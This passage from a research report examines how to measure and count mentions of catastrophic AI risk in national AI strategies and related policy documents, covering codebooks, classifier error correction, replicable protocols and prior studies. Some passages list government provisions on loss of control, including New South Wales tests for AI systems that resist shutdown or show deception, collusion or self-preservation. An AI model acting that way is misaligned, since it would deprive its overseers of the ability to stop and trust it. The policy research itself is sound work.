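| "We support a ban on weapons that select targets without human control." | None | 0 | "Control" refers to the decision to fire, and the text gives no scale of harm. |
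| "Swarms of autonomous weapons could kill civilians in huge numbers." | Catastrophic misuse | 1 | It describes deliberate use and mass deaths. |
| "AI is making phishing and ransomware more common." | None | 0 | The harm is real but not catastrophic. |
| "Attackers could use advanced AI to cut off power and water nationwide." | Catastrophic misuse | 1 | It describes a very large cyberattack. |
| "Some fear that AI will escape human control, but this is science fiction." | Loss of control, rejected | 1 | The government discusses the risk in order to dismiss it. |
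| "We will test the most capable models for severe dangers." | Frontier safety | 2 | It commits to an action but names no particular catastrophe. |
| "We will spend 20 million testing whether models help to make biological weapons." | Frontier safety, catastrophic misuse | 3 | It names the danger and gives a budget for work on it. |

The decisions on autonomous weapons are the most open to dispute. Under the rule in the table, a passage counts only if the text itself describes a catastrophic risk, even if a well-informed reader could infer one. Someone could reasonably argue that any proposal to ban weapons that choose their own targets should count, because all such weapons create a risk of uncontrolled escalation. Counting these proposals would raise the mention rate, particularly among governments that campaign for a ban.

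A government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction has still considered it, so the passage belongs in a measure of attention. Readers can use the "rejected" label to exclude such passages from a list of governments that are worried about the risk, where they would be misleading.

Some passages report other people's views, such as the poll result in Canada's *AI for All* on how many Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. If the codebook accepted any mention of the danger, that sentence alone would count Canada in the numerator. The codebook could exclude it by requiring that the government present the danger as its own concern or as a reason for policy.

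### Why counting "risk" or "safety" misleads

A word search takes little work and is easy to repeat, but the words governments use most often are poor evidence that a strategy discusses catastrophic risk. "Risk" appears in "risk capital", "credit risk" and warnings about the risk of falling behind other countries, and "safety" appears in "road safety", "food safety" and "social safety net". A strategy that promotes AI for bank supervision and self-driving buses could use both words dozens of times without mentioning any danger from AI itself.

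The same search also misses relevant passages. A minister could write that future systems "might keep operating after their owners try to switch them off" without using the word "risk". Adding more phrases to the search finds more of these passages, but it also finds irrelevant ones. For example, "human control" returns passages about autonomous weapons, and "biological" returns passages about medical research.

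Language models handle such cases better than a word list because they can use the context, but they have their own biases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its classifier tended to mark documents as covering a risk when they only contained language about governance, which is very common in national AI strategies.

Results also depend on which model the researcher chooses and how the instructions are worded. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often these choices led to wrong conclusions when researchers used language models to label text. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses tested with state-of-the-art models, and for about half with smaller models. Researchers could also get a result they wanted by trying several set-ups and keeping the most convenient one. Choosing the model and the wording before seeing any results guards against this, but ordinary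 mistakes still need the correction described below.

Topic modelling, the method behind the tool Yelizarova described, has a different weakness. The software identifies the major clusters of terms in a collection of documents, and people then name the clusters. A few sentences on loss of control scattered across several strategies may never form a cluster. The method is therefore good for finding what governments mostly write about, but not for counting topics they rarely mention.

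### Countries, documents and words

The same coded evidence can produce very different percentages. The numbers of qualifying countries and documents in this table are invented, but the last two totals are the OECD's figures for documents and policy initiatives in the Navigator.

| What the researcher counts | Qualifying | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, one strategy each | 12 | 70 | 17% |
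| All Navigator documents | 30 | 1,091 | 2.7% |
| All Navigator policy initiatives | 30 | 2,297 | 1.3% |

Widening the search raises the number of qualifying texts from 12 to 30, because it also finds laws, research programmes and safety institutes. The percentage still falls from 17% to 1.3%, since most of the added records concern matters such as scholarships, computing centres and data sharing, where nobody would expect a passage on catastrophe. Both figures are correct, so someone could choose between them to argue either that governments address the subject or that they ignore it.

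The figure for policy initiatives is also the hardest to defend, because more than half of those records may have no document to read. The definition of the mention rate excludes such records from the denominator.

Shares by country and by document also differ when some governments publish more than others. If 10 of the 54 countries in the Stimson Center's collection had exactly one qualifying document each, the share would be 19% of countries but only 5% of the 213 documents. The country share is the proportion of governments that mention catastrophic risk. The document share is the chance that a policy document picked at random mentions it, so governments that publish more documents have more influence on the result.

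A share of words measures emphasis, so one government can raise it a lot by writing at length. Suppose each of the 70 strategies in the main example has 25,000 words, and the 12 qualifying ones each have a 150-word passage on catastrophic risk. Those passages make up about 0.1% of all the words. If one of the 12 governments replaced its passage with a 5,000-word chapter, the share of words would rise almost fourfold, to about 0.4%, while the share of countries would stay at 17%. Counting passages has the same problem, and Schwab and colleagues caution that their counts of provisions show where the content is dense, not where the obligations are strong.

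The headline figure for how many governments mention these risks should be the share of countries, always reported with the count and the total, as in "17% (12 of 70)". With only the percentage, readers can't recalculate the share for a different total.

### Correcting for classifier error

If software codes the strategies, the reported share is the share it flags, which may differ from the share that actually mention catastrophic risk. Two rates describe the software's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of strategies with a real mention that it flags, and specificity, the share of strategies without one that it does not flag. A researcher estimates both by comparing the software's decisions with those of careful human coders on a set of documents called a calibration set.

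The flagged share has two parts, real mentions that the software caught and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

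*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to judgements by language models. Suppose software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 had flagged the 12 strategies in the main example. The observed share is 12 ÷ 70, or 0.171. The numerator is 0.171 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.071, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The corrected share is therefore 0.071 ÷ 0.8 = 0.089, which is about 9%, or 6 countries, roughly half the original figure.

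A classifier that is right nine times out of ten can be this misleading because mentions are rare. If 6 of the 70 strategies mention catastrophic risk, the software should catch about 5 of them. It should also wrongly flag one in ten of the other 64, or about 6, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The table shows the average result for different numbers of real mentions, with both rates still at 0.9.

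| Countries with a real mention | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 11.8 |
| 35 | 31.5 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 60 | 54 | 1 | 55 |

The missed mentions and the false alarms cancel out when the true count is 35 countries. The raw count is too high if the true count is lower than that, and too low if it is higher. Lee and colleagues show that the point where the errors cancel out depends on the balance between the two kinds of error. In their example, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below 75%.

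When mentions are rare, specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity. With 12 flagged strategies and a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.85 gives a corrected total of 2 countries, 0.95 gives 10, and 0.98 gives 12. Raising the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.95, with specificity at 0.9, lowers the total only from 7 to 6. Specificity matters even more in a search of the whole Navigator. If software with a sensitivity of 0.9 flagged 30 of the 1,091 documents, the corrected number would be about 21 with a specificity of 0.99 and about 9 with a specificity of 0.98.

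The formula can also produce a negative share. If the software flagged only 5 of the 70 strategies, fewer than the 7 false alarms expected from its error rate, the corrected share would be about −4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, calls such negative values meaningless. A result like this suggests that the true specificity is higher than the estimate, that chance produced fewer false alarms than expected, or both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. One extra flagged strategy adds 1.25 countries to the corrected total when the denominator is 0.8, but five when it is 0.2.

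A low flagged share also doesn't prove that mentions are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model that checked the work of automated customer-service agents. The model caught only about a fifth of the types of fault, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing, although there were faults to find. Software that recognises only the phrase "existential risk" could similarly miss other mentions of catastrophic risk in national strategies.

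### Uncertainty in the correction

The corrected figure of 6 countries should be reported with a range. Suppose the researcher estimated the two accuracy rates from 100 other documents coded by hand, 50 with a mention and 50 without, and the software classified 45 of each correctly. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 24%, or up to 17 of the 70 countries. The method treats the 70 strategies as a sample from a larger group. If they are all the strategies that exist, the interval should be somewhat narrower, but still too wide to show whether mentions are very rare or fairly common.

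A larger calibration set would help, but few strategies may mention catastrophic risk, so a random sample might contain none. The researcher could not then estimate sensitivity. Lee and colleagues show that the proportion of real cases can differ between the calibration set and the main set without biasing the correction, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The researcher can therefore add known examples on purpose. When mentions are rare, uncertainty about specificity widens the range most, so most of the remaining effort should go into documents without a mention.

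Before classifying more than 950 AGORA documents, a team from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs AGORA, compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. A test that small can help in choosing a model, but it can't establish specificity for one rare category, because a model with a specificity of 0.9 would have a 53% chance of making no mistakes on six irrelevant documents.

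*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a fuller example, in which a language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On the calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers estimated the range by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random set of papers and slightly different accuracy rates. They had to assume that the model was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs, including kinds of pairs that weren't in the calibration set. The equivalent assumption for national strategies is doubtful, since a model may well do worse on a machine translation from Thai than on a British document. Calibrating separately by language group would test this assumption, if there are enough documents.

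The accuracy rates must also refer to the same unit as the share. *Catching One in Five* describes its corrected figures as rough illustrations, partly because it measured sensitivity for types of fault and the flagged rate for single turns in a conversation. With strategies, the usual mistake would be to test the software on passages and then apply the result to whole documents. Suppose a strategy has 200 passages, none of them on catastrophic risk, and the software correctly classifies 99% of such passages. If its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of wrongly flagging at least one passage, which is enough to flag the whole strategy. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is still 18%.

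For 70 strategies, checking by hand is better than any formula. Two people can read every passage the software flags and discard the false alarms, which leaves only the missed mentions to estimate. The software should therefore be set to flag too much rather than too little. The correction formula is more useful for a search of the full Navigator, where checking everything by hand would take much longer.

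### A protocol that others can repeat

Three practices make such a count checkable: dated snapshots, independent double coding and published passages.

The researcher has to save a snapshot of the Navigator because it changes all the time. The OECD shows when each entry was last updated, and its suggested citation for its earlier database included the date of access, but neither lets a later reader recover the old contents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative bases the current findings in *The MIT AI Governance Map* on a copy of AGORA from 23 March 2026, and Schwab and colleagues deposit numbered versions of their dataset.

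Double coding means that two people code the same text without seeing each other's decisions. In AGORA, a second annotator instead reviews the first one's work and discusses any disagreements, which catches mistakes but doesn't cleanly measure how often two people would agree independently. Percent agreement can also be misleading when mentions are rare. If two coders each found mentions in 6 of the 70 strategies, but never in the same one, they would still agree on 58 strategies, or 83%, because neither found a mention in those. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, would be slightly below zero, meaning that the coders agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

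Publishing each qualifying passage lets readers apply a stricter or looser rule themselves. The author of *Most AI governance doesn't govern* published excerpts and reasoning alongside the scores and invited readers to dispute them. A short protocol could run as follows:

1. Save a dated copy of the Navigator's records and of every linked document.
2. Write down what counts as a national AI strategy, compare the resulting list with an independent one, and fix the list of countries.
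3. Choose the most recent adopted strategy for each country, and record the alternatives.
4. Obtain the full text in the original language, check that it converted properly, and translate it where necessary. Mark any strategy that nobody could read as "not examined".
5. Try the codebook on about ten older strategies outside the sample, revise it, and then fix the codebook, the language model and its instructions.
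6. Let the software flag passages generously. Have two people code every flagged passage independently, along with a random sample of complete strategies in which the software found nothing, and have a third person settle disagreements.
7. Report the number of countries with a qualifying passage and the number examined, then the results for each code and depth level, with frontier safety separate.
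8. Use the sample of unflagged strategies to estimate how many mentions the software missed, and give a range.
9. Repeat the calculation with any document per country instead of the most recent one, and with depth level 2 as the minimum.
10. Publish the list of countries, the codebook, both coders' decisions, and every qualifying passage in the original language and in translation, with its page number.

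## What national AI strategies mostly talk about

Most researchers who analyse national AI strategies study what governments hope to gain from AI rather than which disasters they fear. They largely agree that the main topics are research, skills, the use of AI in business and public services, data, and ethical principles. Their studies are less useful for judging whether governments ignore catastrophic risk, because most of the researchers sorted the text into categories that don't cover it.

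### The topics found in most strategies

Research and education are the most common topics. Researchers hand-coded 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 and sorted the actions they found into thirteen functions of the state. Only "human capital", meaning plans to train or attract people with AI skills, appeared in every strategy. Ethics, research and regulation each appeared in 24, data and support for private companies each appeared in 22, and the use of AI in public services appeared in 20. The researchers give these counts out of 34 but list only 31 strategies, so any percentage is approximate.

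In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, a 2023 Brookings Institution article, Denford, Dawson and Desouza checked the strategies of 34 countries for a longer list of items and found research funding, school education and higher education in all 34. Faveri and Bhasin's figure for research support, 71 of 74, is almost as high. The lower count of 24 probably reflects a narrower definition of research support, since many of the same strategies must be in all three samples.

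Strategies differ more in how governments plan to get people to use AI. *Charting the AI Landscape*, a conference paper (Radu, 2026), compares 25 countries using strategies issued between January 2018 and June 2025. Governments give sustained attention to research capacity and computing infrastructure, mostly through partnerships with business. Some also set out many subsidies, tax credits and public purchasing rules, while others barely acknowledge such measures. A minority of governments want to lead on technical standards, and most defer to existing international ones. Radu concludes that a "pro-innovation paradigm" still dominates. Denford and colleagues find that health care is the only public service that governments in every group plan to improve with AI.

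Ethics is nearly as common in the strategies as research. Faveri and Bhasin found support for the ethical use of AI in 68 of their 74 strategies. They found much less agreement on human rights goals, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion, and they warn that governments may adopt ethical language without acting on it. Azin and Zandhessami describe a similar gap between ethical aims and the regulation needed to achieve them. In their sample, the most common objectives were economic competitiveness and scientific leadership. They collected the documents in January 2025, but every strategy they list dates from 2021 or earlier, so their results describe the first wave of strategies.

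Security is much rarer, appearing in only eight of the 31 hand-coded strategies, where it covered matters such as defence, policing, border control and cybersecurity. Denford and colleagues found no strategy that named defence as a target industry, although they had earlier estimated that the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of federal AI spending in 2022. Strategies that omit security lack the most natural place to discuss AI-assisted weapons.

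### How much of the text each topic takes up

To estimate how much space each topic gets, several teams used topic models. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities:

P(word in document) = sum over all topics of [P(topic in document) × P(word in topic)]

The researcher chooses the number of topics, and the software looks for the mixtures of topics that best fit the texts. If the software assigns 40% of a strategy to a topic with words such as "university" and "talent", roughly 40% of the text resembles other passages on education.

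The researchers who coded the 31 strategies also ran this kind of model, with three topics. The largest, which they named "control" and associated with ethics, regulation, data and national security, made up 39% of the text on average. "Development", which includes research and public services, made up 32%, and "promotion", which includes skills and support for companies, made up 28%. The shares varied widely by country, with control accounting for more than 70% of the German, Danish and Dutch strategies, among others, and development for more than 70% of the Japanese, South Korean and Russian ones. Because the model had only three topics, it had to treat every passage as a mixture of them, so 39% is not the share of pages about ethics and regulation.

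The *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a larger collection of documents, covering 54 countries. It comes from George Mason University and was co-published by the Stimson Center. The collection has 213 documents according to the report's summary, but 221 according to its methods section, which lists 54 national plans and 167 documents from ministries, commissions and other bodies. The team started from the OECD's database, where they found many dead links, and added documents from elsewhere. They then ran the LDA topic model repeatedly and kept the topics that recurred, because LDA can give different topics each time it is run.

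Among the national plans, those of the United States, China and Japan shared a topic that included words such as "workforce", "dataset", "hardware" and "cybersecurity". Thailand, South Korea, Ukraine and Mauritius shared one with "agriculture", "entrepreneur" and "food". But the topic for Spain and much of Latin America included "axis", a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, the word those governments used for their objectives. The method can therefore group countries partly because their officials, or the translation software, use the same words.

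Singh and colleagues also found mostly practical and economic topics when they analysed only the 167 documents that weren't national plans. The five main topics were data and governance, education and training, the economy, contracts and liability, and transport. Of the 38 governments in that part of the study, 27 had documents with elements of all five. George Mason University's summary lists 30 governments with documents on data and governance.

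The Future of Life Institute and PwC built a topic-modelling tool, the National AI Strategy Radar, that labels documents paragraph by paragraph. Yelizarova describes its aim as a surface-level understanding that helps people decide what to read thoroughly. The institute's public dashboard sorts the documents by country, year and topic. The documents came from the OECD's database in February 2022 (Yelizarova 2022, *Global AI Policy*), so the dashboard has the same gaps as the database did then and is a poor basis for comparing how much governments care about a topic.

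### Eight themes in 56 strategies

The x.Machina analysis is more recent, and its sample is closer to the one needed to calculate a mention rate. Writing for LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not rely on keywords, so strategies with different wording could get similar scores.

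They combined the themes into two measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is how much a text stresses what AI should deliver, including growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. Growth and innovation count towards both measures, so the two are not fully independent. Adding a long chapter on start-ups, for example, would probably change a strategy's score on both.

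Antoine and Chalmers then grouped the countries by their scores on all eight themes, which produced four clusters:

| Cluster | Countries they name |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United States |
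| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

They use these results to argue against the familiar three-model picture, in which the United States innovates, the European Union regulates and China directs development through the state. EU members are spread over all four clusters, and China is grouped with India and Japan. Scotland's strategy, also included in the analysis, is in a different cluster from China's and differs from it on governance orientation, but the two are very close on functional emphasis.

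For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan, a comprehensive text that puts the country in the growth-oriented cluster. They describe the legislative recommendations that the US government published in March 2026 as thinner and more targeted. They write that this newer text would place the country elsewhere on the map, but do not say where. The choice of document could matter even more for catastrophic risk, because one paragraph can decide whether a country counts as mentioning loss of control, while it hardly changes a score for growth.

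Other studies group the countries differently. Singh and colleagues found that the United States shared a topic with China and Japan. The researchers who coded 31 strategies put China and Japan under "development" but the United States, India and Singapore under "promotion". Denford and colleagues rated Canada low on all six of their attributes, whereas Antoine and Chalmers placed it among the countries with a balance of themes, including ethics and regulation. Some of this variation is real. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) also found considerable differences in approach across 22 countries and the EU. But the choice of documents and categories clearly contributes. The findings on common topics are more reliable than any of the groupings.

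### The fears that governments do express

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, studied emotional language, which is closer to the subject of catastrophe. They read 22 strategies (1,068 pages) from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They also interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers observed three committees that were drafting strategies.

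They found that governments pair fear with hope to create a sense of urgency. The fears in their examples are about jobs, fairness, privacy and national decline. Finland's government warned of large-scale unemployment, Belgium's described recruiting software that favoured men for technical jobs, and the Dutch government discussed the misuse of personal data. The Czech strategy refers to a "global race for technological dominance", and Iceland's government worried about losing people with specialised education. The hopes include personalised teaching in Malta, better handling of emergency calls in Denmark and easier parking in Germany.

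To check their reading, Bucher and colleagues used software that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, though the Austrian and Icelandic strategies had a larger share of negative sentences than many others. These scores cannot show what a government fears, because a warning about losing investment and a warning about losing control of AI would both count as negative.

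In the interviews, a policy adviser complained of media "hysteria" about AI, and Bucher and colleagues conclude that strategies are partly an attempt to calm public emotions. This may help explain the restrained tone, since officials with that aim might avoid alarming scenarios even if they took them seriously. Three interviews are too few to show how common this was.

African governments also worry about falling behind. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined strategies and policy frameworks from 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements. They quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". They rated the emphasis on development as high in all 14 sets of policy documents. They rated the emphasis on safety as high in two countries (Morocco and Nigeria),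 medium to high in four, medium in one and low in six.

The safety rating covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so a government can receive a high rating without discussing catastrophe. Iluobe and Selvan therefore distinguish "proximate" safety, which concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" safety, which concerns risks such as the concentration of power, weaker human oversight and advanced systems pursuing goals at odds with human welfare. When governments discussed safety, they wrote overwhelmingly about the proximate kind.

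### Whether these studies could have found catastrophic risk

A study can show that a topic is missing only if its method would have detected it. The table shows how each analysis would probably have handled a passage on catastrophic risk.

| Analysis | Nearest category | Could the content have surfaced? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 hand-coded strategies | Regulation or national security | Perhaps, but only as part of a government function |
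| Singh and colleagues | Any topic with similar words | Only if it filled much of the text |
| Yelizarova (dashboard) | Any topic with similar words | Only if it formed a major cluster |
| Denford and colleagues | "Risks", within AI governance | Yes, but mixed with other risks |
| Azin and Zandhessami | National security or ethical AI | Not separately |
| Antoine and Chalmers | Ethics or regulation | Not separately |
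| Radu | Ethical concerns or regulation | Not separately |
| Faveri and Bhasin | A new code, or a broader one | Yes, if the coders gave it a code |
| Bucher and colleagues | Fear of harm from technology | Yes |
| Iluobe and Selvan | Structural safety | Yes for loss of control, less clearly for misuse |

Topic models are the least suitable method for finding a rare subject. In the earlier invented example, the passages on catastrophic risk made up about 0.1% of all the words. Singh and colleagues set their model of the national plans to 15 topics, so an average topic would cover nearly 7% of the text, about 65 times as much. Topics can be smaller than average, but the team kept only those that recurred across runs, which probably made it even harder for a minor topic to appear in the results. The words in a topic can also mislead. In one of the team's topics, "harm" appears beside "consent"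 and "discrimination", and in another, "attack" appears beside "vendor" and "trained model". Given the institute's concerns, the Future of Life Institute's staff would have recognised a topic about extreme risks, but only if the software produced one.

Antoine and Chalmers's method uses a fixed list of eight themes. If a government added a chapter on engineered pandemics, the method might record more emphasis on regulation, or nothing at all. A strategy devoted mainly to such dangers could even end up in the low-salience cluster, with strategies that engage only lightly with each theme. Azin and Zandhessami did record whether governments used scenarios, expert panels and other ways of thinking about the future, but not what those governments expected to happen.

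Denford and colleagues use the most promising label, "risks", but readers cannot tell from their published results which governments wrote about catastrophe. They do not define the term, so it could cover anything from biased lending to human extinction. They also assigned each country to the cluster it resembled most, so a country could join a cluster marked high on "risks" without discussing any. China is in the cluster that scores high on every part of AI governance, including "risks", yet they describe it as devoting very little energy to limiting AI's possible harms.

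Coders who draw their categories from the text are more likely to pick up catastrophic risk. Faveri and Bhasin worked this way, so their full list of codes is worth checking for it, although they might have put a few passages under a broader heading such as national security. In the study of 31 strategies, the coders looked for government actions, so they would not have coded a passage where a minister only described a danger.

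Bucher and colleagues provide the best evidence among the general studies, because they were looking for fear and read every strategy in their sample. They quote no passages about mass deaths or uncontrollable machines, which would have been obvious examples if governments had often written about them. This suggests that such fears were not prominent in European strategies before 2020, though some strategies may have mentioned them. Bucher and colleagues say in their introduction that AI policy documents appeal to ideas such as superintelligence, but they do not count how many do. Their sample also ends more than two years before the launch of ChatGPT.

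*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how to search policy documents for omissions, although it covers a different subject. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares them with what governments named in 117 policy and regulatory documents, most of them from a group of 47 countries and territories. Governments tended to name familiar things such as large language models and investment, and to miss materials, chip packaging and networking hardware. Liu and Turobov could identify these gaps because they had a list of what to look for. The list doesn't include catastrophic risk, but the same approach would work with one that did.

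## How much catastrophic-risk content studies have found

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of catastrophic-risk mentions across the whole OECD collection. Existing inventories of AI policy don't provide one. Schwab and colleagues, who began their search in the Navigator, note that its 89 country profiles often show a country's policies and their status, but not what duties those policies create or for whom. They add that the Egyptian Centre for Responsible AI compared 35 governance frameworks but treated each one as a whole, and that the Stanford AI Index covers only the bills that G20 countries pass.

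Five smaller studies come closer to answering the question. They counted different things, including legal provisions, words and documents, and most drew mainly on documents other than national AI strategies, so averaging their results would make no sense. But each gives some idea of how often governments write about these dangers and in what kind of document.

### Loss of control and CBRN weapons in twenty jurisdictions

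The strongest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, because they looked specifically for loss of control and CBRN weapons. They covered the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no company building frontier models, including Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026 they searched laws, bills, official guidance and strategies, and usually recorded each relevant section as one "provision". They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

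A document entered the dataset if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained a provision on one of the four subjects that responds to risks specific to such AI. Only provisions on loss of control or CBRN weapons automatically counted as responding to such risks. The researchers looked for these provisions before applying the general test, because they might otherwise have rejected a document about AI in general before reaching the one relevant section. They then labelled each provision with the risks it covers, but only if a specific passage supported the label.

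This rule is stricter than a mention rate because if a minister warned in a strategy that people might lose control of AI but promised nothing in response, the warning would not count as a provision. The results are therefore closer to a count of documents with a depth of 2 or more on the scale described earlier. But the rule is also looser, because a provision can count as covering loss of control without involving serious or large-scale harm. For example, a requirement that office software obey a stop command could qualify.

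The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 documents. The clearest figures are for risk assessment, where 11 provisions cover loss of control and 11 cover CBRN weapons, though some may count towards both because a provision can cover several risks. Fundamental rights and cyber risks have 21 each, democracy and the manipulation of society have 15, and the concentration of power has five. Another 29 cover risks that cut across domains. Other figures in the study imply a little over 60 risk assessment provisions in total, so loss of control and CBRN weapons each appear in roughly one in six.

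The 11 CBRN provisions in this area come from between three and seven of the 20 jurisdictions. Five are from EU documents, one is from Singapore and one is from Taiwan, but Schwab and colleagues do not name the jurisdictions behind the other four. The 11 loss-of-control provisions, including five from EU documents, come from between two and seven jurisdictions. Other researchers can request the full records, which would show the exact numbers.

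The figure for CBRN weapons is lower among prohibitions. Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns these weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. The prohibitions cluster around manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where existing law often already bans the conduct. Schwab and colleagues also compared them with the areas where participants at the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and the rule of law, considered firm bans necessary. Only a few jurisdictions have prohibitions in the areas on that list with the most severe potential harms. More than half of those prohibitions concern loss of control, but this figure is harder to interpret because nearly three-quarters of the loss-of-control prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates.

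Tests for these dangers are also rare. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, four call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those are in one framework from New South Wales, Australia. Two call for "human uplift" testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a user could already do, such as whether a chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon. One is in an EU code and the other is in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own work.

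### Which documents contain these provisions

Schwab and colleagues name documents from six jurisdictions that cover at least one of the two risks. They describe the content briefly, so the middle column shows only what they report.

| Jurisdiction and document | What it covers | Type of document |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Developers assess loss of control and CBRN weapons, among other risks, and in some cases must not proceed | Voluntary code that binds only its signatories |
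| Singapore: AI Verify testing framework (2025) | CBRN weapons, before a model's release | Voluntary framework |
| Taiwan: AI Risk Classification Framework (2026) | CBRN weapons, within a scheme of 15 domains for sector authorities | Guidance |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Human approval for critical actions by autonomous systems | Strategy |
| Australia: New South Wales AI Assessment Framework (2026) | Limits on self-replication, emergency stop switches, tests for resistance to shutdown | Guidance, compulsory for state agencies |
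| United Arab Emirates: AI ethics documents | A ban on systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people | Mostly non-binding principles |

Only the Indian document is a strategy under the study's classification, which counts action plans and white papers as strategies too. A researcher who read only the main national strategies of these six jurisdictions could miss every document in the table. The list is probably incomplete, because Schwab and colleagues do not list each risk that the UK documents name. They write that the UK names a wider range of risks than any jurisdiction outside the EU framework, in documents that recommend rather than require.

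The table also shows that the number of loss-of-control provisions depends heavily on how the term is defined. New South Wales asks whether a system resists shutdown and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation, which is close to what AI safety researchers worry about. The Emirati ban on deceiving people could apply to an ordinary customer-service chatbot. If the codebook required serious consequences, the ban on deception would not count, and the ban on hurting people would be borderline. Removing these provisions would eliminate most of the loss-of-control prohibitions in the dataset.

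South Korea's law creates the opposite problem. Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample that has written its own binding duties for developers to assess risk before release, and these apply to models above a very high threshold of computing power. The law's risk categories include critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but it names neither loss of control nor CBRN weapons. Although a Korean developer might well have to examine whether its model helps people build weapons, a search of the law for catastrophic risk would find nothing. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international AI treaty, also mentions neither risk, so the eight jurisdictions in the sample that signed or negotiated it gained no provisions on them.

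Frontier safety is more common than either catastrophic risk. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar body that evaluates models, though only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its test results. Some governments include such work in their strategies. Singapore, for example, committed to testing frontier models in its 2023 strategy.

Schwab and colleagues chose the 20 jurisdictions to cover different regions and levels of influence, and they warn against generalising from them. The sample excludes the United States and China, and therefore California's frontier AI law, which uses "catastrophic risk" as a legal term. It also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have written more about weapons. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which favours the EU in any comparison of coverage.

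They also relied heavily on a language model, which helped extract 471 of the 587 records in the dataset (the 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences). A researcher checked every field against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. These checks should catch most wrong labels but are less likely to catch a provision that both the model and the researcher missed, so the counts are more likely to be slightly low than high.

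### Artificial general intelligence in the documents of eleven countries

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a 2025 working paper from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues used a much simpler method. They counted ten keywords in official documents from 11 countries, the EU and other international organisations: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. They report that none of the countries' documents addresses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with cognitive abilities comparable to or beyond those of humans.

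This table shows three of their keyword frequencies, converted to occurrences per 1,000 words, and the main documents from their list. Russia is one of the 11 countries but is missing from their keyword table.

| Country | "Risk" | "Safe" | "Ethic" | Main documents listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 8.9 | 6.8 | 2.3 | Voluntary safety standard, consultation on responsible AI |
| United Kingdom | 7.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, a bill in the House of Lords |
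| Israel | 6.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | Policy on AI regulation and ethics, draft privacy guidelines |
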